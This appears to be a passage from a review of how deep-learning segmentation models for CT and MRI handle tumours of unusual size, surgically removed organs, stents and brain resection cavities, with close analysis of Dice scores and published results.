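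Kidney tumours in adults show a similar trend. *Fully automated segmentation and classification of renal tumors on CT scans via machine learning* (2025) reports a Dice score of 0.83 for tumours of 4 cm or more and 0.65 for smaller ones. *Performance enhancement method by using the probabilistic estimation for kidney tumor segmentation* (2026) divides 63 patients from the KiTS19 collection into thirds by tumour volume. Four methods scored 0.52 to 0.56 in the smallest third and 0.83 to 0.85 in the largest.

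Part of this advantage comes from the Dice score itself. Suppose a model draws the outline of a spherical tumour 2 mm too far inside its true edge, whatever the tumour's size:

| Tumour diameter | Tumour volume | Volume left out | Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.5 ml | 0.4 ml | 0.36 |
| 3 cm | 14 ml | 5 ml | 0.79 |
| 10 cm | 524 ml | 60 ml | 0.94 |

The error at the edge is the same in every row, but the edge makes up a smaller share of a large tumour. For a small inward error t and a diameter d, the score is about 1 − 3t/d. The 10 cm tumour therefore gets the best score even though the model left out 60 ml of it, more than four times the volume of the 3 cm tumour.

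Buser and colleagues also measured the distance between the edges of the two outlines, ignoring the largest 5% of distances. The median was 7.2 mm, and it did not depend on tumour volume (p = 0.99). This suggests that the network drew the edges of small and large tumours about equally well, and that much of the difference in Dice scores came from how the score is calculated.

The network missed three tumours altogether, measuring 1.2, 1.9 and 5.7 ml, and arithmetic cannot explain these misses. The distance measurements could not include these tumours because the network predicted no edge for them. All three belonged to children with tumours in both kidneys. Only six of the 45 children had this condition, and their tumours had a median volume of 8 ml, compared with 307 ml for children with a tumour in one kidney. Buser and colleagues suspect that training biased the network towards large tumours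 in one kidney. They also point out that small tumours can look much like the surrounding kidney.

Detection rates are a useful cross-check because they don't depend on Dice. *A convolutional neural network for fully automated total metabolic tumor volume delineation in patients with aggressive Non-Hodgkin lymphoma* (2026) reports them by lesion volume for a cancer that can form many separate lesions. In 707 scans, the network found 56% of lesions between 0.1 and 1 ml and 98% of those above 100 ml. In 60 scans from an external dataset, it found 92% of the 50 lesions above 100 ml.

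A network that detects most lesions can still measure their volume inaccurately. Judging by the lesion counts and mean volumes, the network's total tumour volume was about 1.5% below the manual total in the main dataset and 19% below it in the external one, where the lesions were larger on average. The data do not show whether lesion size caused the larger shortfall.

### Size relative to the training data

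"Large" means different sizes in different studies, so these results do not conflict. A remnant of a few millilitres was large for Luque and colleagues' model, while a tumour of 5.7 ml was too small for Buser and colleagues' network to find. The children's tumours ranged from 0.78 to 1,757 ml, and half were bigger than 200 ml, so a 500 ml tumour was not unusual in that training set. The lymphoma dataset had 357 lesions above 100 ml. The Basel algorithm, by contrast, was trained on nodules of at most 14 ml, assuming they were roughly spherical, and then tested on T4 tumours with a mean volume of 210 ml.

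Sorting test patients into those with small and large tumours therefore doesn't necessarily show how a model handles outliers. The kidney studies cover the upper end of an ordinary collection of patients, which may be well inside the range a model has learned. Wide size categories can also hide the most extreme cases. *Mamba-enhanced codebook learning with anatomical constraints for liver and tumor segmentation in 3D CT volumes* (2026) describes liver tumours up to 25 cm across but puts everything wider than 50 voxels in one group. With 1 mm voxels, that group would include both a 6 cm tumour and a 25 cm tumour. A better division would separate tumours within the training range from those beyond it.

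Studies also differ in organ, scan type and network, so comparisons between them don't isolate the effect of tumour size. A cleaner experiment would train one network with large tumours and another without them, then test both on the same patients. *TotalVibeSegmentator* (Graf, Platzek and colleagues, 2024) reports a loosely similar experiment with organs. Its network, also known as VIBESegmentator, outlines 71 structures on MRI scans of the torso. Most of the training scans came from a German population study whose volunteers have fewer abnormalities than hospital patients.

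To find failures, the researchers ran a late version of the network and an older abdominal network on 1,000 scans. They measured how well the two sets of outlines agreed and inspected 40 scans where agreement on at least one organ was more than two standard deviations below average. They called an outline faulty if it left out at least 10% of an organ or overshot by at least 10%. The new network produced faulty outlines in 12 of the 40 scans and the older one in 35. Both made errors on cysts and horseshoe kidneys, which are joined at the bottom, and both outlined only part of abnormally large kidneys and spleens.

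Graf and colleagues chose these scans because the networks disagreed on them, so the figures are not failure rates for patients with unusual organs. If both networks had left out the same half of an enlarged spleen, their outlines would have agreed and probably nobody would have inspected the scan. Both networks were wrong on at least seven of the 40 scans, since the two counts, 12 and 35, add up to 47.

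Graf and colleagues then corrected the faulty outlines, added those scans to the training set and repeated the exercise with another 1,000 people. They report that the network performed better with cysts and changes in size, and that only extreme cases still caused errors. This is fairly weak evidence that the problem was a lack of similar patients in the training set, because they give no count for the second round and did not run the old and new versions on the same scans.

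### Fluid and stents around the liver

In patients with advanced disease, fluid called ascites can collect in the abdomen, and doctors may insert a stent, a small tube, to keep a blocked bile duct open. Anderson, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Contouring of Contrast and Noncontrast Computed Tomography Liver Images With Fully Convolutional Networks*, developed a model that outlines the liver on CT. According to Woodland, Wood and colleagues (2023), in *StyleGAN2-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Imaging*, the model did well on new scans of normal livers but failed completely on images that showed a stent and ascites. Kristy Brock worked on both papers, so this account comes from a group that knows the model well, but the account does not give the number of patients.

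*A pipeline for automated deep learning liver segmentation (PADLLS) from contrast enhanced CT exams* (2022) shows a patient in whom two other networks also marked ascites as liver. The researchers corrected this without retraining the networks. Because simple fluid is darker than liver on these scans, they removed everything below a brightness threshold from the outline. In that patient, their full method had about half the error of one network and a fifth that of the other. This kind of fix works only for an abnormality that someone has anticipated and can describe with a simple rule.

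Some apparent errors by commercial software also involve patients with stents. *Evaluation and failure analysis of four commercial deep learning‐based autosegmentation software for abdominal organs at risk* (2025) examines the worst liver outlines from Limbus, one of the products. Four of the six patients had a bile-duct stent or drain, and in three of them the device had let gas into the liver. Some of the apparent errors may be in the reference outlines, because clinicians have no agreed rule on whether the gas-filled region counts as liver. In one patient, the clinician included the drain and a gas bubble, while Limbus tried to leave them out. In another, the clinician left out the gas-filled region above a stent.

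## Tests on abdominal scans after organs were removed

Surgery changes the abdomen more than fluid or a stent does, because an organ disappears and its neighbours can move into the space. In *Analyses of Missing Organs in Abdominal Multi-Organ Segmentation* (2012), Suzuki, Linguraru and colleagues examined how this affected software that predated today's neural networks. The software used an atlas, a map of where each organ usually lies, built from scans of ten people with normal anatomy. It stretched the atlas to fit a new scan, then adjusted each organ's position to match the brightness of nearby voxels.

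This method could not leave an organ out, so it put the label for a missing organ on another organ. In a patient without a right kidney, the liver had shifted down into the empty space, and the software labelled the bottom of the liver as kidney. In a patient without a spleen, it labelled the left kidney as spleen. A third patient had lost both the spleen and the left kidney, and the software put those two labels on stomach and intestine that had moved into the gap. These errors also make the outlines of healthy organs wrong, because any liver labelled as kidney is missing from the liver's outline.

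In a follow-up, *Multi-Organ Segmentation with Missing Organs in Abdominal CT Images*, Suzuki, Linguraru and Okada used the poor fit to detect missing organs. Their program flagged an organ as missing if its fitted centre was in an unusual place or the tissue inside its outline had an unusual texture. It then dropped that organ from the atlas and outlined the rest again, which improved the average overlap in nine patients who had had surgery. The detector was right in 93.3% of 90 decisions, covering ten organs in each patient. Only about 11 of those decisions involved a missing organ, so labelling every organ as present would have been right about 88% of the time. The 93.3% was also measured at the threshold that worked best on these same patients.

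### False gallbladders in the UK Biobank

A neural network doesn't fit an atlas and can leave a label unused, so it could in principle avoid this error. To test this, Rickmann and colleagues trained a network with nnU-Net's design on 42 MRI scans, nine of them from people without a gallbladder. They tested it on 952 UK Biobank scans, 352 of which showed no gallbladder. On average over five trained versions, the network marked a gallbladder in 91 of those 352 people (26%). The count varied widely between versions, with a standard deviation of 31 people.

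A shortage of training scans without gallbladders only partly explains the errors. Nine of the 42 training scans (21%) had no gallbladder, nearly six times the share in the UK Biobank. Training the network on those nine scans more often (oversampling) reduced the number of false gallbladders by about 25, but the network then missed about 15 more real ones.

| Method | False gallbladders (352 people without one) | Missed gallbladders (600 people with one) |
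|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net | 91 (26%) | 63 (10%) |
| nnU-Net with oversampling | 67 (19%) | 77 (13%) |
| nnU-Net, false organs deleted using the surgical record | 0 | 63 (10%) |
| HALOS using its own classifier | 11 (3%) | 58 (10%) |
| HALOS using the surgical record | 2 (0.6%) | 35 (6%) |

### How HALOS uses surgical history

HALOS, the method Rickmann and colleagues developed, adds information about whether the organ is present while the network is still producing the outlines. The first half of an nnU-Net, the encoder, condenses the scan into feature maps, which are coarse grids of numbers that respond to particular patterns. The second half, the decoder, expands these maps in stages into full-size outlines.

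HALOS attaches a small classifier to a late stage of the encoder to estimate whether the gallbladder is present. Training the classifier requires only a yes-or-no label for each scan, which takes far less work to produce than an outline. The researchers could therefore use many more UK Biobank scans, including 349 from people without a gallbladder.

The yes or no then enters the network at the point between encoder and decoder, and again before each decoder stage. At each point, a small additional network looks at the feature maps and the yes or no, and calculates a scale a and an offset b for each map:

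new map = a × old map + b

Suppose one map has the value 8 wherever the scan shows something like a gallbladder. If the answer is "present", the network might learn to multiply by a = 1 and add b = 0, which leaves the 8 unchanged. If the answer is "absent", it might use a = 0.1 and b = −1, which turns the 8 into −0.2 and makes the later stages less likely to draw a gallbladder. The true answer comes with the scans during training, and in use the answer can come from the patient's surgical record or the classifier.

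The comparison with nnU-Net is not quite fair, because HALOS was trained on hundreds of extra scans. But Rickmann and colleagues also trained a version that used the classifier and the extra scans but didn't feed the classifier's answer into the decoder. This version marked false gallbladders in 15% of people, compared with 3% for the full method, so most of the remaining improvement came from feeding the answer into the decoder.

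A hospital that knows about the operation could delete the false gallbladder afterwards, but this can leave a hole in the liver. The gallbladder normally sits in a hollow on the underside of the liver, and many of the false ones lay partly or wholly inside the liver. Because the network gives each voxel only one label, deleting one of these turns its voxels into background instead of liver. HALOS acts before the network has chosen its labels, so the same voxels can still be labelled as liver.

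The holes seem to have been small. On 11 scans with full outlines, the average Dice score for the liver was 0.938 after deletion and 0.939 with HALOS. A developer might also fill the holes by giving each deleted voxel its next most probable label, although Rickmann and colleagues did not test this. HALOS had a clearer advantage in people who still had a gallbladder, where using the surgical record reduced the number of gallbladders missed from 63 to 35.

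Both approaches need an accurate surgical history, which Suzuki and colleagues warn can be missing or corrupted, so the classifier is useful as a fallback. *Multi-head automated segmentation by incorporating detection head into the contextual layer neural* (2026) describes a related design, in which a detector checks each slice of a scan and suppresses the outline if the structure is absent. It worked on slices without the structure, but those are common in ordinary training scans, while scans missing a whole organ are much rarer.

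The kidney results show how much HALOS depends on its classifier. Rickmann and colleagues used 46 training scans, six without a left kidney and two without a right. In the UK Biobank test set, four people lacked a left kidney and two lacked a right. nnU-Net's rate of false left kidneys was 20%, and HALOS reduced it to zero. For right kidneys, HALOS reduced the rate only from 100% to 70%. The classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on present and absent organs) was 0.93 for left kidneys but 0.58 for right ones, where guessing would score about 0.5.

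The rates for the right kidney come from two people and five versions of each network. They also make the error look larger than it was, because even one marked voxel counts as a false organ. Rickmann and colleagues report 129 falsely marked voxels for nnU-Net and 16.5 for HALOS. A real kidney would fill thousands, so the false right kidneys were probably tiny.

### Seven networks on the RAOS scans

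Cancer surgery can change much more of the abdomen than gallbladder removal, which usually leaves the rest as it was. *Rethinking Abdominal Organ Segmentation (RAOS) in the clinical scenario* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of CT scans from 413 patients with abdominal disease, mostly cancer, at two institutions. Of these, 317 had had no organ removed, 22 had lost part of an organ, and 74 had lost at least one whole organ.

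An experienced oncologist outlined up to 19 organs per scan by hand, and a second one checked the outlines. Many other recent datasets were made by correcting a network's output, which could leave outlines of absent organs in the reference.

Luo and colleagues trained seven networks on 220 patients who had not had surgery, then tested them on 67 other such patients and on both surgical groups. The hallucination ratio in the last column is the share of missing organs that a network marked anyway, averaged over eight organs.

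| Network | Dice, no surgery | Dice, part of an organ removed | Dice, whole organ missing | Hallucination ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.806 | 0.63 |
| RepUX-Net | 0.828 | 0.830 | 0.747 | 0.94 |
| 3D UX-Net | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0.763 | 0.82 |
| nnFormer | 0.811 | 0.788 | 0.757 | 0.60 |
| Swin UNETR | 0.832 | 0.830 | 0.749 | 0.89 |
| TransBTS | 0.832 | 0.816 | 0.752 | 0.84 |
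| UNETR | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.719 | 0.90 |

All seven networks' Dice scores were lower when a whole organ was missing, by between 0.053 and 0.082. The same happened with an nnU-Net trained on AMOS, a separate public dataset, so the pattern doesn't depend on one set of training scans. That network's Dice score, averaged over 12 organs, was 0.828 without surgery and 0.783 with an organ missing.

The results for partial removal are less clear. Luo and colleagues say every network did worse after surgery, but four of the seven average scores changed by about 0.002 or less. nnU-Net's score fell by 0.025, and more than a third of that drop came from the heads of the thigh bones. The other six networks outlined these bones about as well as before, so surgery probably didn't cause that part of the drop.

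An average over 19 organs is also insensitive to partial removal, because when a surgeon removes part of one organ, the other 18 may look much as they did before.

### What the RAOS averages hide

Six of the seven networks marked a left kidney in every patient who lacked one, and all seven marked a left adrenal gland, a small gland above the kidney, in every patient who lacked that. These results come from very few patients. nnFormer, the exception for the left kidney, had a ratio of 0.67, which is what two false kidneys in three patients would give.

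The Dice scores also suggest that nnU-Net drew a left kidney in three patients who had none. Its average score for the left kidney was 0.958 in patients without surgery and 0.910 in the 74 patients with a missing organ, where the standard deviation was 0.189. If three of those 74 patients scored zero for this reason and the other 71 averaged 0.948, the overall average would be 0.910, and the zeros alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.187. In that case, nnU-Net outlined real left kidneys almost as well as it did in patients without surgery, and the three zeros account for most of the decline.

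The same effect explains much of the drop in the overall average from 0.867 to 0.806. Eight of the 19 organs were missing in at least some patients, and these eight account for 71% of nnU-Net's decline. The size of the drop varied widely between organs. The gallbladder's score fell from 0.806 to 0.547, while the score for the liver, which no patient had lost entirely, fell only from 0.967 to 0.954. Scoring alone doesn't explain the decline, because some organs that were still in place were also outlined less accurately, such as the duodenum (the first part of the small intestine), whose score fell from 0.721 to 0.648.

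Luo and colleagues took their hallucination ratio from Rickmann and colleagues, so it has the same weakness. Example images would help readers tell specks from whole organs, and one of the paper's peer reviewers asked for pictures of the failures in each group. Reporting the volume of each false organ would help more.

The gallbladder results suggest that training on examples of missing organs helps. In RAOS, nnU-Net marked a gallbladder that wasn't there in 68% of cases, after training on no patients who had lost an organ to surgery. The figure was 26% in the UK Biobank test, where 21% of the training scans lacked a gallbladder. The comparison is rough because the two studies also differ in scan type and in how ill the patients were.

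The results for male organs also suggest that training on scans without an organ may help a network avoid hallucinating it. About 41% of the RAOS patients were women, so the networks had probably trained on many scans without a prostate. nnU-Net's hallucination ratio was 0.24 for the prostate and 0.38 for the seminal vesicles, well below its ratio for the gallbladder. But its ratio for the right kidney was also low, at 0.33, although both men and women have one. RepUX-Net, trained on the same patients, had a ratio of 0.89 for the prostate, so such training is evidently not enough for every network.

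### The pancreas after partial removal

Looking only at the organ that the surgeon operated on is a better way to see how well a model handles partial removal. Böhm, Andel and colleagues (2026), in *MKNet-family architectures for auto-segmentation of the residual pancreas after pancreatic resection*, did this with CT scans taken within four weeks of surgery from 81 patients. In 61 of them, surgeons had removed the head of the pancreas, the duodenum, the gallbladder and the bile duct, then reconnected the digestive tract. In the other 20, they had removed the tail of the pancreas.

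The researchers tested several models, including TotalSegmentator, a widely used whole-body model based on nnU-Net. They ran the published version 2.10.0 without further training. Its average Dice score for the pancreas was 0.807 on 82 scans of people with a normal pancreas and 0.612 on the scans taken after surgery. The distance between the edges of the two outlines, measured as for the Wilms tumours, rose from 8.7 mm to 31.2 mm.

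Part of the fall in Dice occurs because the same boundary error lowers the score more for a smaller organ, as it did for small tumours. The average pancreas measured 73.5 ml in the normal scans and 23.3 ml after surgery. If both were spheres with the same error all the way round, the score would fall from 0.807 to about 0.71, which would account for roughly half the observed drop. The true share is probably smaller, because surgery shortens the pancreas more than it thins it. The two groups also contained different people. Those with a normal pancreas had an average age of 47, against 67 for the surgical patients, some of whom were scanned because doctors suspected complications.

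Training on scans from after surgery improved the edges more than the overlap. Böhm and colleagues trained eight other models on normal scans and then on surgical ones, and tested each on patients held out from training. The models' Dice scores on the surgical scans ranged from 0.597 to 0.660, little better than TotalSegmentator's. Their edge distances ranged from 11.5 to 16.1 mm, about half of TotalSegmentator's or less, probably because TotalSegmentator more often marked tissue far from the real remnant.

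The outlines could be useful despite a low Dice score. Ten radiologists reviewed the outlines from one of the trained models, which had an average score of 0.644. By the most common rating for each scan, 79% of the outlines needed minor changes or none. But for 30 of the 81 scans, at least one radiologist wanted no changes and at least one other wanted substantial ones. The radiologists noticed that the model tended to leave out shrunken, fatty or cystic parts of the pancreas and often included part of the blood vessels leading to the spleen.

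A model that looks for tumours can also make mistakes near the edge of a cut organ. *An Automated Radiomics Framework for Postoperative Survival Prediction in Colorectal Liver Metastases* (2026) reports that its model marked false tumours in only two test patients. One had already had part of the liver removed, and the model marked two tumours near the cut edge. The other had a widened bile duct. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few such abnormalities.

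### Larger whole-body training sets

Whole-body models now train on far more scans than the networks in RAOS did. For *CADS*, Xu, Navarro and colleagues (2025) assembled 22,022 CT scans from more than 100 centres and trained a model to outline 167 structures. Its average Dice score across 18 public datasets was 0.024 higher than TotalSegmentator's. The model also did better on most structures in 2,864 cancer patients from a Zurich hospital. These results are averages over structures and datasets, so they don't show whether the model outlines organs that patients have had removed.

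A dataset this large should include many people who have had surgery, but their labels may be wrong. Only 21% of the scans came with any human outlines, and models supplied the rest. If a model outlined a gallbladder in a person who had none, that error could become a training label.

Xu and colleagues check how closely the shapes of the generated labels match known anatomy, and they leave out the least plausible 10% of scans when training one of their three model variants. This check might miss a false gallbladder that has a normal shape. It might also reject a correct outline of an unusual organ, and the researchers acknowledge that the filter may remove labels for "clinically important pathological or atypical anatomy".

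About a third of the scans (7,172) come from the National Lung Screening Trial, which excluded anyone who had had part of a lung removed. A specialist reviewed the model's outlines for the Zurich patients, but looked at only three cases per structure, all with scores close to the median. Such a review shows typical quality and would probably miss an outline of an organ that isn't there.

Some newer models outline whatever structure a user names in a typed request. According to *MedVeriSeg* (2026), these models almost always draw something even if the structure is not in the image. If a user asked for the left kidney of a woman whose left kidney had been removed, the model would therefore probably outline something anyway.

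### Effects on measurements and radiotherapy

The harm from a false organ depends on its size and on what the software does with the outline. A few false voxels would barely change a reported volume, but a full-size false kidney would double the reported kidney volume of someone with one kidney. If its voxels came from the liver, the reported liver volume would also fall. Labelling 150 ml of a 1,500 ml liver as kidney would lower it by 10%, which could matter to a surgeon deciding how much liver to remove.

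Measurements of organ function can go wrong in the same way. *Measurement of Glomerular Filtration Rate using Quantitative SPECT/CT and Deep-learning-based Kidney Segmentation* describes a network that outlines both kidneys on CT so that software can measure the radioactive tracer inside them and estimate how fast they filter blood. The network made an error in a patient with a single kidney, which the researchers attribute to training it to outline two. In another patient, it wrongly included a tumour, but the estimate was off by only 2.5% because the tumour contained very little tracer. Similarly, if the network outlined a false kidney on tissue with little tracer, the measured kidney volume would rise a lot but the estimate of function would barely change.

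In radiotherapy, clinicians use outlines of healthy organs to limit the dose each one receives. Luo and colleagues warn that inaccurate outlines could lead to undertreated tumours and unexpected side effects. Suppose the woman without a left kidney needs radiotherapy, and the average dose to all her kidney tissue must stay below 18 gray (Gy), the unit of absorbed dose. Her plan would give her right kidney 24 Gy. If the software also mislabels a same-sized piece of bowel, which would receive 4 Gy, as a left kidney, the calculated average falls to 14 Gy and the plan appears safe, even though the dose to her only kidney is above the limit.

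A false organ could also lie inside the area that needs treatment, such as the space from which surgeons removed a cancerous organ. If the planning software applied the usual dose limit to that false organ, it would reduce the dose to tissue that might still contain cancer cells.

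## Tests on brain scans after tumour or epilepsy surgery

After brain tissue is removed, fluid mostly fills the space because the skull is rigid, whereas abdominal organs can move into the space that surgery leaves. On T1-weighted MRI, the type of scan that most brain software uses, the cavity looks dark, like the fluid in the brain's natural chambers (the ventricles). *Automatic and standardized reporting of perioperative MRIs* (Bouget, Faanes and colleagues, 2026) notes that a recent cavity may also contain air, blood or protein-rich material. The surrounding brain can shift, the ventricles can change size, and scar tissue can form.

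Blood left by surgery is a particular problem for software that looks for tumour. Hospitals often inject a contrast agent that makes many tumours look bright, an effect called enhancement. The blood can look bright too, but it is already bright before the injection, so a model needs scans from before and after to tell the two apart.

The most extensive operation is hemispherectomy, a treatment for severe epilepsy that starts in one half of the brain. Surgeons either remove most of that half or cut its connections and leave much of the tissue in place. Removal destroys the rough left-right symmetry of a normal brain, and disconnected tissue can shrink over time.

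Models have two tasks on these scans: finding tumour that the surgeon left behind or that has grown back, and labelling the healthy brain around the cavity, for example to measure whether treatment has shrunk the hippocampus, a structure important for memory.

### Finding tumour that remains or returns

HD-GLIO is a segmentation model built for people who had already had glioma surgery. Its developers reported median Dice scores of about 0.9 for enhancing tumour. In *Evaluation of the HD-GLIO Deep Learning Algorithm for Brain Tumour Segmentation*, Sørensen, Carlsen and colleagues (2023) then tested it on 60 adults having routine follow-up scans at a Copenhagen hospital.

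HD-GLIO or the radiologists marked enhancing tumour in 31 of the 60 patients, and the median Dice score for those 31 was 0.40. It was 0.86 in the 13 patients with more than 1 ml of tumour and 0.00 in the 18 with less. The latter median was zero because in 12 of the 18, only HD-GLIO (seven patients) or only the radiologists (five) marked any tumour. HD-GLIO marked tumour in 19 of the 24 patients in whom the radiologists marked it, and in 7 of the 36 in whom they did not.

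Agreement on tumour volume was much closer, with a concordance coefficient of 0.997, where 1 is perfect. But one patient's 103 ml tumour made up 44% of the total volume in the study, and missing a 0.2 ml tumour barely affects the coefficient. Sørensen and colleagues suggest that these misses may not matter much for tracking volume if a radiologist knows about them and reports the small tumours. They would matter more to a hospital using the model to spot a recurrence early.

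Surgical scars explain only some of the errors. HD-GLIO missed at least one lesion in 15 patients, and in three of them a missed lesion was in scarred tissue. It mistook something else for tumour in nine patients, and in three of them this was scar tissue. Many of the other missed lesions were tiny or faint. The developers' larger test set contained only patients whose glioblastoma had started growing again, while many of the Copenhagen patients had little or no enhancing tumour. Surgery probably made the task harder mainly by removing the large tumours that the model outlines well.

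A second study tested a network trained mostly on scans taken before surgery. Wan, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-segmentation of Adult-Type Diffuse Gliomas*, first trained the network on data from the Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) challenge, an annual contest that at that time used scans taken before surgery. They then fine-tuned it on 100 patients from their own institution, using ten of them to check progress, and tested it on 97 others. The median Dice score was 0.807 for the 16 newly diagnosed patients and 0.698 for the 81 with recurrent tumours.

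In the worst cases, with Dice scores below 0.3, either the enhancing tumour lay inside a resection cavity or the tumour was small or faint. In the published example of each type, the model marked none of the tumour. Wan and colleagues do not say how many such cases there were.

A radiologist rated the outlines from 1 to 5, giving the model's outlines an average of 3.57 and the human outlines 3.64, a difference that chance could explain. All six of the model's outlines that scored only 2 came from patients with recurrent tumours. But patients with recurrent tumours made up 84% of the test set, so this is only weak evidence that recurrence caused the poor outlines.

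### Larger postoperative training sets

Bouget and colleagues had far more postoperative data. They trained one network on 2,648 scan sessions to find residual tumour and another on 2,275 to outline the cavity, as part of a system that writes standardised reports before and after surgery. With four types of MRI scan as input, the mean Dice score was 0.70 for residual tumour and 0.77 for the cavity.

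These scores come from cross-validation, which tests each network on held-out patients from the same collection. They also use whichever probability cut-off worked best, which makes them somewhat optimistic. Scores could be lower at a hospital outside the collection.

Results for residual tumour differ greatly between groups of patients, which the average does not show. The table compares scans from BraTS, which by then included patients who had had surgery, with scans from two other cohorts, labelled STO and SUH.

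| Cohort | Residual tumour: Dice | Patients with residual tumour detected | Cavity: Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| BraTS | 0.80 | 98% | 0.75 |
| STO | 0.62 | 95% | 0.82 |
| SUH | 0.47 | 77% | 0.76 |

The residual tumours averaged 15 ml in BraTS and 3.7 ml in SUH, and the same error at the edge lowers the Dice score more for a small tumour. Timing probably matters too, because BraTS included later scans, taken when much of the blood has cleared, while the other cohorts contained only scans from soon after surgery. Tumour size and timing varied together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Cavities were similar in size across the cohorts, and their scores varied much less.

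With only the contrast-enhanced scan, the network marked residual tumour in 49% of patients who had none. Adding the scan taken before the contrast injection lowered this to 36%. The two tests used almost the same patients, so a difference in patients is unlikely to explain the improvement. Bouget and colleagues attribute it to better separation of tumour from blood. With all four scan types the rate was 29%, but that test left out more than 400 of the original sessions.

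### Filling the cavity before labelling the brain

Software that labels healthy brain structures has a different problem. FreeSurfer, a widely used program, aligns each scan with a standard brain, and a large cavity can disrupt the alignment. FastSurfer does a similar job with a neural network, but it can also fail on brains unlike those in its training set. Pollak, Kügler and colleagues (2025) point out in *FastSurfer-LIT* that no dataset with accurate labels for the whole brain exists for patients with lesions, so developers can't simply train the network on operated patients.

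They change the scan instead of the labelling model, in four steps:

1. A person or another program supplies a mask that covers the tumour or cavity.
2. A network replaces everything inside the mask with synthetic healthy tissue, which is called inpainting.
3. FastSurfer or FreeSurfer labels the altered scan as if it showed an intact brain.
4. The software replaces all labels inside the mask with a lesion label, so that later measurements can leave the synthetic tissue out.

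The network in step 2 is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a realistic image by removing a little noise at a time. It learned from 1,315 scans of brains without large lesions. To fill a cavity, it starts with noise inside the mask and removes it using the real tissue outside as a guide. It alternates between three viewing directions so that the new tissue fits its surroundings in all of them. It leaves voxels outside the mask unchanged.

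Testing this is difficult because nobody knows the correct labels for a damaged brain. Pollak and colleagues therefore started with 100 scans without lesions, labelled them with the ordinary software, and deformed both scans and labels with a simulation of tumour growth. They also added the lesion patterns of people with multiple sclerosis (MS) to 39 other scans. To score the labels, they took the largest distance between the predicted and reference edges after discarding the top 5% of distances. The table gives the average scores in millimetres, and lower is better.

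| Inpainting method | FastSurfer, simulated tumours | FreeSurfer, simulated tumours | FastSurfer, simulated MS | FreeSurfer, simulated MS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.16 | 3.27 | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| Virtual Brain Grafting | 2.69 | 1.42 | 2.42 | 1.28 |
| SynthSR | – | 4.47 | – | 3.02 |
| FastSurfer-LIT | 1.34 | 1.33 | 0.61 | 1.14 |

Virtual Brain Grafting copies tissue from a healthy donor brain, and SynthSR redraws the entire scan without needing a lesion mask. Both inpainting methods sometimes gave worse results than leaving the lesion unfilled.

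FastSurfer-LIT did best in every column, but the reference labels came from the same software under test. The distances measure how closely inpainting restores the software's usual output, not whether that output was correct. The masks also matched the simulated lesions exactly, which hand-drawn masks of real cavities will not do.

An expert then compared FastSurfer-LIT with Virtual Brain Grafting on 50 scans of real patients with tumours or cavities, without knowing which method had produced which labels. The expert preferred FastSurfer-LIT in 38, preferred Virtual Brain Grafting in three and could not decide in nine. The expert also counted serious failures, such as a missing fold of the brain or part of the cerebellum labelled as cortex, and found one for FastSurfer-LIT and 14 for Virtual Brain Grafting. About half the scans were ones on which the two methods disagreed strongly, so these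 counts do not give failure rates for ordinary patients.

This comparison did not include FastSurfer without inpainting, which is what a hospital would otherwise use. Pollak and colleagues describe the labels FastSurfer produced without inpainting as visually plausible in one patient with a cavity from epilepsy surgery. The benefit of inpainting on real patients' scans is therefore less certain than the simulated results suggest. In another experiment, on 15 pairs of scans from before and after epilepsy surgery, FastSurfer-LIT generally reproduced the earlier thickness of the cortex better than Virtual Brain Grafting did. This experiment also did not include FastSurfer without inpainting.

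### Invented tissue in large cavities

Inpainting fills the cavity with one plausible version of the missing tissue, but it cannot recover what the surgeon removed. The larger the cavity, the less the surrounding tissue determines what the filled-in region should look like. The share of a spherical cavity's volume that lies within 5 mm of real tissue falls from 88% when the cavity is 2 cm across to 33% when it is 8 cm across.

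Pollak and colleagues state that their method handles lesions of any size, but their main results do not give accuracy by size. Step 4 prevents invented tissue from being measured directly, but that tissue could still affect the labels just outside the mask, because the labelling software uses the altered scan as context. That risk seems likely to grow with the size of the cavity, although this is an inference.

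The mask can also cause errors. If it leaves part of a cavity uncovered, the network may extend the cavity into the masked area because that fits the surroundings. The researchers recommend enlarging the mask in such cases.

A good score in an inpainting competition is little evidence that a method can fill a large cavity in a brain distorted by a large tumour. Kofler, Steinbauer and colleagues (2023), in *The Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Challenge*, explain that no scan can show the healthy tissue that would lie under a tumour. The organisers instead blank out healthy areas elsewhere in the same brain and score how well each method restores them. They choose small areas in brains with large tumours and large areas in brains with small ones.

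### Outlining the cavity

Reliable outlines of cavities would supply the mask for inpainting and let researchers study how much tissue surgeons need to remove. *Automated segmentation of postsurgical resection cavities on magnetic resonance imaging* (Seo, Ripart and colleagues, 2026) introduces MELD-PostOp, which outlines the cavity but not the healthy structures around it.

The researchers collected scans from 1,102 children and adults after epilepsy surgery, 969 of them from 27 centres and the rest from a public dataset. They trained an nnU-Net on 965 of these scans and kept the other 137 for testing, including 87 from two centres that contributed no training scans. They compared MELD-PostOp with three existing tools. Epic-CHOP and ResectVol look for differences between scans taken before and after surgery, while RESSEG is a neural network that needs only the scan taken after surgery.

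| Tool | Cavities missed (of 137) | Median Dice, all patients | Median Dice, temporal lobe | Median Dice, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELD-PostOp | 2 (1%) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Epic-CHOP | 16 (12%) | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| ResectVol | 21 (15%) | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| RESSEG | 62 (45%) | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.00 |

RESSEG's results fit the idea that a model makes more errors on cases that are scarce in its training data. Most of the adults in its developers' dataset had had surgery on the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain. RESSEG did about as well as Epic-CHOP and ResectVol on cavities in that lobe, but it missed at least half of the cavities elsewhere.

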